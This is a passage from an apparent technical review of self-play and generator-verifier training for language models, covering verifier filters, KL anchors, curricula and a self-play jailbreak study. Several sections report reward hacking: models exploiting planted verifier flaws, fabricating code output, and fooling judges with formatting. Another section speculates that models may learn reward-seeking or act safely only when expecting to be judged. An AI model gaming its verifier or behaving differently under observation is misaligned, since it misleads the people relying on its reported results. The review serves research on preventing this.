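In every version, most of the answers the solver trained on were wrong. The mask roughly doubled the number of problems with correct answers for the 8-billion-parameter model, but added only problems with wrong answers for the 4-billion-parameter model. That may explain the results better than variety does, since variety rose by a similar amount in both cases. Dineen and colleagues attribute the difference in results to capacity, because a larger model can more easily find other ways to say something. A gentler mask that kept 85% of tokens raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy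 to 39.3%.

More than four fifths of the 8-billion-parameter model's improvement came from the small AMC and AIME sets. Its score fell by 1.8 points on MATH500 and rose by 4.6 on OlympiadBench, a much larger competition set.

Dineen and colleagues also tested the problems outside the loop that produced them. They took the last-round problems from several 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on dropout problems averaged 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on ordinary R-Zero problems, so dropout kept its advantage even with wrong answers removed. But the dropout run also supplied more problems with confirmed answers, which may account for some of the gain.

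Applying the mask only when the proposer generated problems for the solver, and not during the proposer's training, still raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's accuracy to 42.2%. Much of the benefit therefore requires only more varied sampling from the existing proposer, not a better one. Raising the sampling temperature also adds variety, but at 1.5 or above the proposer could no longer produce enough valid problems to fill a batch.

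Dropout directly preserves variety in word choice. Broader measures of diversity also improved, but the questions in the published examples are mostly wordier, with longer stories around school arithmetic. Dropout also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote problems for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

### Entropy bonuses

The most direct remedy is to pay the model for being unpredictable. An entropy bonus adds β times the entropy *H* to the expected reward. For a single choice between templates, the best policy is then

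$$\max_p\;\sum_i p_i r_i+\beta H(p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_i\propto e^{r_i/\beta}$$

Ordinary training destroyed the balance between the equally good templates A and B in the earlier example, and the bonus restores it. With β = 0.1, A and B each get just under 50%, and the useless template C gets 0.3%.

A language model, however, has far more bad options than good ones. With 1,000 useless templates instead of one, the same bonus would make the proposer use them 77% of the time. Halving β would reduce this to 2%. A good value of β therefore depends on how many bad options there are and how much worse they score, and both change during training.

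Entropy also measures variety in tokens, not skills, so a proposer could earn an entropy bonus by changing only the names and numbers in one kind of problem.

Chae and colleagues suggested explicit entropy regularisation for self-play but did not test it. Dineen and colleagues tested two related methods, KL-Cov and Clip-Cov, but not a plain entropy bonus. Both methods limit the updates that reduce entropy fastest, which make already likely, well-rewarded tokens even likelier. KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of such tokens, and Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update.

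For the 8-billion model, the methods raised the solver's accuracy from 39.4% to 41.6% and 41.5%. For the 4-billion model, KL-Cov lowered it from 38.3% to 37.0% and Clip-Cov left it about the same. Neither method changed the proposer's questions much, even when the solver improved. Measures such as length and the number of distinct numeric values stayed within 2% of ordinary R-Zero. By contrast, dropout made the 4-billion model's questions more varied but its solver worse.

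Accuracy also didn't track entropy in an experiment without self-play. Dineen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with an answer key, and its entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10. A light mask that kept 95% of tokens left the final entropy 3.8 times as high, but accuracy was similar, with the masked model ahead on four of seven benchmarks. High entropy preserves the chance of finding something better but doesn't guarantee that the model will find it.

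### When the opponent supplies the variety

Co-training can also increase diversity. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model attacks its own safety training. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A separate, fixed classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

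The attacker wins by obtaining a harmful answer or by provoking a refusal of a harmless request. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker earns extra reward for preserving the request's original intent. These rules keep the defender from winning by refusing everything, much as balanced examples keep a verifier from rejecting everything.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks and often asked for help with a disinformation campaign, regardless of the starting request. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more varied by a measure based on sentence meaning.

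The likely reason is that a learning defender removes the reward from any attack that becomes common. This works like a repetition penalty, except that it depends on what the defender has learned rather than on how similar two texts look. An attacker can't avoid it by rewording an attack the defender has learned to resist. But it could return to an old tactic after the defender has lost that resistance, so varied attacks at any one time don't rule out cycling.

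R-Zero's proposer narrows even though its solver also changes. One difference may be that a defender can learn to stop a working attack, whereas an R-Zero proposer can keep earning reward for badly posed questions that the solver will never answer consistently. The fixed classifier may also help. The varied starting requests can't be the whole explanation, because the attacker with a fixed target also received them and still narrowed.

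The defender benefited from self-play. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter model on two sets of adversarial prompts:

| Training | WildGuard test | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original safety training | 16.9% | 74.2% |
| Defence against a fixed set of attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 4.7% | 30.8% |

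In ordinary self-play, each role reasons privately before it writes. When Liu and colleagues removed that reasoning, the attacks were the least varied of any they compared, even less varied than those from the attacker with a fixed target. Yet the resulting 14-billion-parameter defender was about as robust as the one from ordinary self-play. It was also safer than a defender trained on fixed attacks, and attack variety evidently doesn't explain why. Training against attacks aimed at its current weaknesses may have mattered more.

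Hidden reasoning made a larger difference for Llama models. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama defender without it complied with 53% of the harmless requests. With the full method, which also includes training on ordinary conversations, the defender complied with 94%.

Liu and colleagues also proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, as the judge defines safety. The proof relies on the defender always being able to refuse and get a reward of zero, so it never has to accept a negative reward. The success rates in the table show that training stopped well short of this.

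### What varied training may encourage

More diverse reinforcement learning may have a drawback that none of these experiments measured, which is that it could make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on it. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis and analyses a mathematical toy model. In the toy model, enough variety in training could make such reasoning dominant by the end, even when it was very rare at the start.

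This could happen because adding more kinds of task leaves fewer updates for a trick that works on only one of them. If 1,000 training updates are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, such a trick gets about 100 updates, and with 100 kinds it gets about 10. A strategy that works on every task can gain from all 1,000 updates in both cases, as long as progress on one task carries over to the rest. The shared parameter in Ding's model of majority voting had the same advantage.

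Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. The framework is meant to quantify arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. Reward-seeking need not produce bad behaviour. A model might notice it could cheat on a programming test, conclude that a grader would probably catch it, and write an honest solution. A model can also hack its reward without having a concept of reward.

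In co-training, the same verifier often judges many different kinds of problem. As the variety of problems grows, the generator gains less from learning a trick that works on one kind and more from learning what the verifier accepts. This may lead to correct solutions if the verifier is accurate, but if it has a flaw that affects every kind of problem, varied training would reward the generator for finding that flaw.

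Ordinary tests could easily miss this. Liu and colleagues tested their defender with judges not used in training, and it still performed better than the original model. This is good evidence that the defender didn't just learn tricks that fool only one judge, but it can't show whether the defender behaves safely for its own reasons or because it expects to be judged.

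## Fixed anchors: ground truth, filters, frozen models and old opponents

Even with varied training, a generator and a verifier can drift together, because both can settle on a mistake that affects every kind of problem. An anchor limits this drift by staying fixed while the two models learn, or by changing much more slowly than they do. Answer keys, data filters, frozen copies of a model and stores of old samples can serve as anchors.

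### What an anchor does in the *xy* game

In the *xy* game, where one player pushes *xy* down and the other pushes it up, the players circle or spiral outward at any pace. Now add a pull of strength *L* toward an anchor at (*a*, *b*). If both players take a step of size η at the same moment, then

$$x'=x-\eta\,[\,y+L(x-a)\,],\qquad y'=y+\eta\,[\,x-L(y-b)\,]$$

With the anchor at the equilibrium, (0, 0), each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − η*L*)² + η². For η = 0.1 and *L* = 0.1 this factor is 0.9901. Without the pull the distance doubled in about 140 steps, and with it the distance halves in about 140 steps. A very weak pull isn't enough, because *L* has to exceed roughly half the step size before the spiral turns inward. (If the players alternate, even a tiny pull works.)

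The anchor may also be in the wrong place. With the anchor at (1, 0) and a pull of *L* = 1, the players settle at (0.5, 0.5). Training looks stable there, but each player could do better by moving if the pull were removed. Weakening the pull to 0.1 moves the resting point to about (0.01, 0.10), much closer to the equilibrium, but the players then need about 140 steps instead of 7 to halve their distance from the resting point.

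Game theorists have studied the same trade-off in much larger games. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) introduced magnetic mirror descent, which pulls each player's strategy toward a reference strategy called the magnet. According to *The Harder Path* (2026), a stronger pull makes the strategies converge faster, but to a slightly different equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) adds that if the magnet stays fixed, an opponent can always gain something against the final strategy.

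One way around this is to move the anchor to the point where the players settle, then let them settle again. Moving it to (0.5, 0.5) brings them to (0, 0.5), and moving it there brings them to (−0.25, 0.25). Each move divides the distance from equilibrium by √2, so after ten rounds the distance is about 0.03. This works because the *xy* game itself leads the players to the equilibrium once the circling stops. *NashDreamer* reports no known general convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent with a moving magnet.

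### Filtering what enters the training data

Before any reward applies, a data filter decides which problems the models may train on. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter in self-play. A single 4-billion-parameter model writes short Python programs as the proposer and predicts their output as the solver. The filter runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs succeed and print the same output. With the filter off, every task in a readable format enters the training pool.

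They also varied the rewards:

- The solver earns a reward either for predicting the program's real output or for agreeing with its other attempts. In the second case, an answer that 12 of 16 attempts share earns 12/16, whether or not it is right.
- The proposer earns the share of the solver's attempts that fail. The reference answer is either the real output or the output that the proposer itself claimed.

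They ran the same experiment on a toy language with 15 operations on whole numbers, in which every valid expression has exactly one value. The table gives the accuracy on test programs for the seven combinations they tried:

| Filter | Proposer's reference answer | Solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
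| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

On Python, every version collapsed without the filter. When the filter was used, even a solver that was never given a real output reached 67%.

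The unfiltered runs collapsed in two ways. When the reward was agreement, all 16 attempts converged on the same answer regardless of the program, and within about 200 steps the reward was nearly perfect while true accuracy was nearly zero. When the reward was for matching the real output, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output changes from run to run, for example because it depends on how Python orders a set. The output of such a program is close to random, so the solver learns nothing from being rewarded for matching it.

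The toy language separates these explanations. Its expressions can't have ambiguous values, and there the runs with real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter. The runs that rewarded agreement still got worse. (The toy test had only 150 problems, so a difference of four points is within one standard error. The falls to 38% and 18% are clear, but the gains to 60–63% are less so.)

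Surprisingly, among the unfiltered Python runs that rewarded agreement, the one whose proposer used real outputs collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer writes cleaner programs, which makes it easier for the solver's attempts to agree. But both runs ended near zero, and on the toy language the proposer with real outputs had the better final score, 38% against 18%, so the effect may be specific to the Python runs.

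### How leaky a filter can be

Few filters are perfect, so Pu and colleagues also let a random share of the failing programs through. In these runs, the solver was rewarded for agreement, and the proposer used its own claimed outputs. With 5% of failing programs let through, test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% let through, but only 0.4% with 40%.

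An average over several kinds of test hid this collapse. At a 40% leak, the average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value, because it included easier and less closely related tasks. The gap on the training tasks gave a much earlier warning.

Waiting before loosening the filter didn't help. In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but by step 500 it was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the strict run. This is odd, since a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. Some of the difference may be chance.

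Pu and colleagues compare these results with the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which training on a fixed set of problems improves as long as a verifier accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. At a 40% leak, the filter still admitted all valid programs and only 40% of invalid ones, yet training collapsed. This doesn't contradict the theory, because here the filter judges problems instead of solutions, the reward is agreement, and bad problems also change what the proposer writes next. It is, however, a warning against applying the theory to self-play.

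Even the strict filter did not prevent a plateau. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems until about step 440, and then stopped. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the pool. Loosening the filter added no useful problems, so Pu and colleagues recommend better curricula or regularly adding outside tasks.

### Does filtering matter more than the reward?

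Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more for stability than reward design does. Their Python results support this, but in their toy language a ground-truth reward was enough to prevent collapse. They explain this exception by saying that the toy language acts as a built-in filter. If so, the essential condition is that every problem has a definite answer, and a filter is one way to ensure that.

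They also tested a narrow range of rewards. The proposer's reward always rose with the solver's failures, so unanswerable programs earned the highest reward. Other self-play systems give no reward for a problem that the solver never solves, or give the highest reward when it succeeds half the time. Such rewards might not be enough without a filter, since a proposer could still produce programs that are only partly random, but we can't tell from this experiment.

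He et al. found that the outcome of training on agreement varied greatly between models, depending on whether a model was already more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Pu et al. argue that a model's initial beliefs determine which wrong consensus it approaches, and that the filter determines whether it gets there. They couldn't test how the two interact because all their runs used one 4-billion-parameter model.

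The main limit on the claim is that running a program twice takes little compute and is almost never wrong. A filter for proofs or legal advice would usually have to be another model. CoVerRL used a model as its filter, and when that model was frozen, it did hardly better than voting alone. A learned filter's mistakes also tend to follow a pattern, unlike the random leaks in this experiment, so the proposer could learn to produce the bad problems that get through.

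### Anchoring self-play in human questions and documents

Outside material can also raise the ceiling that remained under the strict filter. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small set of human-written questions to the R-Zero loop. The resulting system, R-Few, gives the proposer zero to five of them as examples before it writes a new question, and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. R-Few takes its human-written questions from WebInstruct, using 1% or 5% of the 232,000 in that collection.

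These are averages over nine benchmarks of maths and general reasoning:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero, no human questions | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few, 1% of the human questions | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% of the human questions | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary training on the full collection | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The larger model did about as well with 5% of the collection as with all of it. But the human questions explain only part of R-Few's advantage over R-Zero. On the five maths benchmarks, R-Few's 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.0%, compared with 67.6% for R-Zero. Without the rule that selects questions of medium difficulty, it scored 69.1%, so more than half of the advantage seems to depend on that rule, which the next section covers. The proposer's preliminary training to follow the required format also contributed.

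The human examples did keep R-Few's proposer from drifting, and its questions stayed steady in length and variety. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered mainly because the questions became very long. Human questions from one subject tended to help most in that subject.

R-Few mainly anchors the questions, because the solver's majority vote still supplies the answers to the generated ones. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) anchors the answers too. Its proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The proposer can therefore set questions that it couldn't have answered from memory, and the reward no longer depends on the solver's most common answer. Liu and colleagues note that the accuracy of R-Zero's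 majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 63% during training.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, SPICE raised the average score over eleven benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%, while R-Zero reached 39.5%. SPICE also beat R-Zero on the three other models. In a test of the documents' contribution, the model scored 43.9% with them and 40.7% without. A fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer gave 43.0%, so a stronger proposer did not fully make up for not learning alongside the solver.

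Both roles kept improving. An early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% when it faced questions from later proposers, and success on an early proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers. Testing each model against an old version of the other is a good way to tell progress from cycling.

However, the documents are a weaker anchor than running a program, because the model itself interprets the passage and judges whether the question has only one answer. If it misreads the passage, the wrong answer becomes the label.

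### Checking against the truth some of the time

When true checks are possible but expensive, a natural compromise is to use them only occasionally. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tried this on sums of decimal numbers. They built specific flaws into an otherwise perfect verifier and trained two models for 500 steps. These are the final accuracies with the flawed verifier alone:

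| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen, 1.7 billion | OLMo, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The two keywords had such different effects because each came with a different habit. A model that learned to write "Certainly" still did the sum afterward, while a model that learned to write "python" produced some code and then made up the code's output. Once nearly every answer contained the keyword, all the rewards were equal and learning stopped. By then, only the model that wrote "Certainly" could add.

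To generalise this, Egashira and colleagues compared the true correctness of answers containing a given phrase with that of the average answer. They then used 51 phrases as flaws, rewarding one per run. Phrases that were common at the start and associated with wrong answers tended to cause collapse, while those associated with right answers tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers usually disappeared before the model learned to exploit them. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" were about equally associated with wrong answers, but the model initially used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its answers and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" reduced the final score to 0.02, while rewarding "let me verify" left it at 0.89. An error rate measured before training would therefore be a poor guide to how often true checks are needed.

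They then replaced the flawed verifier with the true one at regular intervals. Using the true verifier on one step in ten was enough to lift most of the plateaus. With the "python" flaw, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the true verifier on every other step.

In most cases the model kept including the keyword but also learned to do the sum correctly. The flawed verifier then accepted everything and produced no update, so all the learning came from the true steps. A 500-step run with one true check in ten has only 50 true steps, which is why progress resembled slow ordinary training. In the collapsing case, nine flawed steps rewarded made-up output for every true step that discouraged it.

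Egashira and colleagues kept the verifier fixed. In co-training, each true check might be more useful because it could also supply labels for the verifier, as gold examples do in Soft-SVeRL. But the verifier could also develop new flaws between checks, which would make the checks less useful.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows why a guarantee requires some outside check. Suppose that in one world every answer the verifier accepts is right, and in another some accepted answers are wrong. If training uses only the verifier's verdicts, it proceeds identically in both worlds, so no analysis of the training records can tell them apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based on those records is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right answers. People can often pick out answers that look suspicious, but they use outside knowledge about correctness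 to do so.

They also propose a way to use a limited number of checks, which they call audits:

1. Check some of the accepted answers for true correctness.
2. Find the change in the model's weights that would make the errors among them less likely.
3. Remove the part of that change that would affect how fast the verifier's acceptance rate rises.
4. Add the rest to the ordinary update.

If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the accepted answers are all the right ones plus any errors it misses. So if acceptance rises as fast as before while accepted errors fall, the number of right answers must be increasing.

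In one test, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace a series of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them still gave 95.2%. Acting directly on the errors that audits find seems more efficient than occasionally swapping verifiers, although the two methods were tested on different tasks. The test also favoured auditing because the verifier had a single planted flaw, so a few audits revealed what most of the errors looked like.

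### Staying close to a frozen model

A KL penalty uses a frozen copy of the model as the anchor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective. If π is the model and π_ref the frozen reference, that objective and its best solution are

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

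where β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem correctly 10% of the time, hits on a flaw in the verifier 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. The verifier gives 0.8 to a correct solution, 1 to the exploit and 0 to a failure. The best solutions are then:

| Strength of the penalty, β | Correct | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
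| 0.05 | 15% | 85% | 0% |

The penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. A penalty strong enough to keep the exploit rare therefore also prevents most of the learning, while a weak one lets the exploit become common. The best strength depends on how good the verifier is.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found both the benefit and the cost. They trained small models on GSM8K with either a rule-based answer checker or another small model as the judge. The judge could see the correct answer, but models learned to fool it with extra brackets and formatting tags. These are the accuracies on the test set:

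| Verifier and size of the trained model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Answer checker, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty prevented the larger model from collapsing almost completely with the judge, but lowered the smaller model's score by eight points with the reliable checker. Ackermann and colleagues got better results in all four cases by penalizing large gradients instead of distance from a reference, including 67.8% in the case that had collapsed. They reason that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward, where a slight change in the answer changes the score a lot. They warn that penalizing gradients wouldn't help against a flaw that affects a broad range of answers.

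The KL penalty is not a dependable defence in self-play either. Pu and colleagues used one with β = 0.01 in every run, including those that fell to nearly zero. A stronger penalty might have prevented that but slowed learning.

In long runs, the model may move so far from its reference model that the penalty outweighs the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) deals with this by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, much like moving the anchor in the *xy* game. Ackermann and colleagues found that such resets helped a lot on one summarisation task. A 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without. Of the three other models, two also improved and one stayed about the same. On a general instruction-following task, however, resets helped only one of three models, and only slightly.

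Resets can also undo the protection. If the model reaches the best solution before each reset, five rounds at β = 0.25 produce the same model as one round at β = 0.05. In the example above, the exploit's share would rise from 14% to 85%. Real runs stop well short of the best solution, and Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the penalty did not reproduce the benefit of resets. They think that continuing to train after the reward levels off moves the model to a flatter region, where the reward is more accurate. A reset is still safe only if the model hasn't begun to exploit the verifier, so it makes sense to check against ground truth first.

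### Training against old opponents

In the *xy* game with alternating steps, the players circle forever, but their average position over a full circle is the equilibrium. More generally, *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that when two players with opposed interests both follow mirror descent, a standard learning rule, the average of their strategies converges to equilibrium.

In 1951, the mathematician George Brown described fictitious play, a procedure in which each player replies to the other's whole record of past moves. If two people playing rock-paper-scissors each reply only to the other's latest choice, they will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If they reply to the whole record instead, a player who has often used rock still has to worry about paper, and over time both records approach one third of each move. In 2015, Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot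 and David Silver adapted this to machine learning as fictitious self-play, in which an agent learns to reply to its opponents' average past behaviour.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the computer game StarCraft II in 2019, applied the same principle on a large scale. Its developers kept frozen copies of earlier agents in a "league". The main agents played against both these copies and current opponents, and played more often against those they had trouble beating. An agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would therefore soon start losing to it again. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses.

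Generator-verifier systems usually store old outputs instead of old models. OpenAI's prover-verifier game, for example, kept the solutions of all earlier provers. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much storing old outputs helps. It modified the method of *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, in which a discriminator's scores train a small model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, by drawing half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons. The batch stays the same size, and the generator still trains only on its own new answers.

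The experiments covered two generators, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, four sets of prompts and three judge models. Old comparisons improved the result in all 24 combinations. Averaged over the prompt sets, the gain was 1.0 to 2.0 points for each pairing of generator and judge. The 24 results aren't independent, because they share prompts and trained models, but the gains are fairly consistent for such a simple change.

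The discriminator also became steadier. In one pair of runs with 748 updates each, its accuracy on new answers fell below 50% six times without the pool and once with it, and its lowest accuracy rose from 41.4% to 46.1%. Below 50%, it scores the small model's answers above GPT-5-Chat's more often than not, so for many prompts the reward pushes the small model in the wrong direction.

The pool makes the reward change less when the generator changes suddenly. Suppose GPT-5-Chat gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the generator currently does the reverse. The ideal discriminator scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio between GPT-5-Chat's probability of giving it and the generator's, so A scores 2.77 higher than B. If the pool contains equal numbers of A and B and fills half the batch, the difference falls to 2.01.

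But a pool of old answers can also push the generator past its target. Suppose the generator now matches GPT-5-Chat exactly, with 80% A and 20% B. A discriminator trained only on new answers would score A and B equally. With the same pool of old answers, it would still score A 0.77 higher than B and push the generator too far toward A. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would amplify the error.

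Ma and colleagues limit this bias by keeping only comparisons from about the last 16 steps. The discriminator can therefore forget a trick that the generator drops for longer than that, so the pool is better at smoothing out sudden changes than at stopping slow cycles. VARL samples randomly from everything since the start of training, which covers slow cycles too, but each period's share of the sample shrinks as the run goes on.

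## Curriculum schedules that keep problems at a useful difficulty

Anchors can prevent a collapse, but training may still plateau. For example, self-play under Pu and colleagues' strict filter stopped improving once the proposer could add almost nothing new. A curriculum schedule is meant to maintain the supply of useful problems by controlling which ones the solver trains on and how hard they are.

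A solver trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because all its attempts get the same reward. Most schedules therefore target problems that the solver sometimes solves. In self-play, the main way to get these problems is by rewarding the proposer for generating them.

### Rewards for problems of the right difficulty

The simplest such reward is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a right-or-wrong reward when the solve rate is *p*. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, which peaks at *p* = ½ and falls linearly on either side. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), which gives a problem no reward if the solver never solves it or if it is among the easiest 30% of its batch, and a reward of 1 − *p* otherwise.

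| Solve rate | *p*(1 − *p*) | R-Zero | SGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5, or 0 if among the easiest 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.1, or 0 if among the easiest 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rules treat solve rates of 10% and 90% alike, while SGS strongly prefers the harder problem. It doesn't push the proposer all the way to nearly impossible problems, because it estimates each solve rate from only eight attempts. A problem with a true solve rate of *p* goes unsolved, and so earns nothing, with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. Ignoring the 30% rule, its expected reward is

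$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

which is highest at a solve rate of 26%. With 16 attempts, the peak would move down to 17%.

Huang and colleagues justify their target of one half with a formula from earlier work. According to that formula, the KL divergence between the current solver and the best one under a KL penalty of strength β is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²). But if the best solver is the one given in the previous section, the exact divergence is log(1 − *p* + *p*e^(1/β)) − *p*/β, which the formula approximates well only when the penalty is strong. At β = 0.1, the exact value is 4.3 for *p* = 0.5 and 6.7 for *p* = 0.1. Hard problems can therefore leave the solver more to learn, but it also needs more attempts to find a right answer to learn from.

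Unsolved problems can also become useful if failed attempts earn different rewards. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), tasks can come with subtasks that a program can check, so attempts that all fail the full task may still complete different numbers of subtasks. A schedule doesn't need a proposer if plenty of problems already exist. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Self-Evolving Curriculum, a method that chooses between difficulty levels by the size of the advantages they produce.

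### How R-Zero schedules its questions

Each round of R-Zero has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays frozen. The solver answers each question ten times, and *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer earns the reward above minus the penalty for repetition.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 new questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the question stays only if between three and seven answers match the most common one.
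3. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, with the most common answers as labels.

Training the proposer improved the solver's results. A 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 42.6% on seven maths benchmarks before training, 45.0% after training on questions from an untrained proposer, and 49.9% with the full method. For an 8-billion-parameter solver, the scores were 48.6%, 52.1% and 53.7%. Removing the filter in stage 2 lowered the smaller solver's scores by 1.7 points on maths and 4.5 on general reasoning. R-Few selects questions of medium difficulty in a similar way.

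The questions also became harder, as intended. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the first round's solver got 59% of that round's questions right, but only 47% of the third round's. Each round's solver scored between 50% and 59% on that round's questions. Such a schedule makes the reward curve even harder to interpret than usual. In R-Few, which alternates five proposer steps with ten solver steps, Yu and colleagues saw the solver's reward drop sharply whenever new questions arrived.

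However, *p* in R-Zero measures agreement among the solver's answers, and an ambiguous question can also split them. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that the reward reflects only how confused the solver is. The filter removes questions with very little agreement, but it keeps a question if five of the ten answers share the same mistake. Such mistakes become more common as questions get harder, so the schedule makes its labels less reliable. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement between several solvers, but an ambiguous question could earn that reward too.

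Wrong labels don't fully explain why R-Zero later declines. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse when 71% of its labels were still right, while the 4-billion model performed best when only 49% were. Results were worse when one model both set and solved the questions. Its score peaked after the first round, and in every round fewer of its labels were right than with separate models.

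### Self-Guided Self-Play

R-Zero's proposer can write about any kind of maths, whereas SGS works toward a fixed list of targets. These are 3,323 theorems in Lean, mostly at school and competition level, and the aim is to prove as many as possible. The solver, the proposer and a third model called the guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem prover with 7 billion parameters. A round has five steps:

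1. For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer reads it and writes one simpler theorem that might help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its statement.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
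5. The proposer trains on the solve-rate reward multiplied by the guide's score.

The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the theorem's conclusion from 0 to 4. It also gives a redundancy rating of 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. The score is

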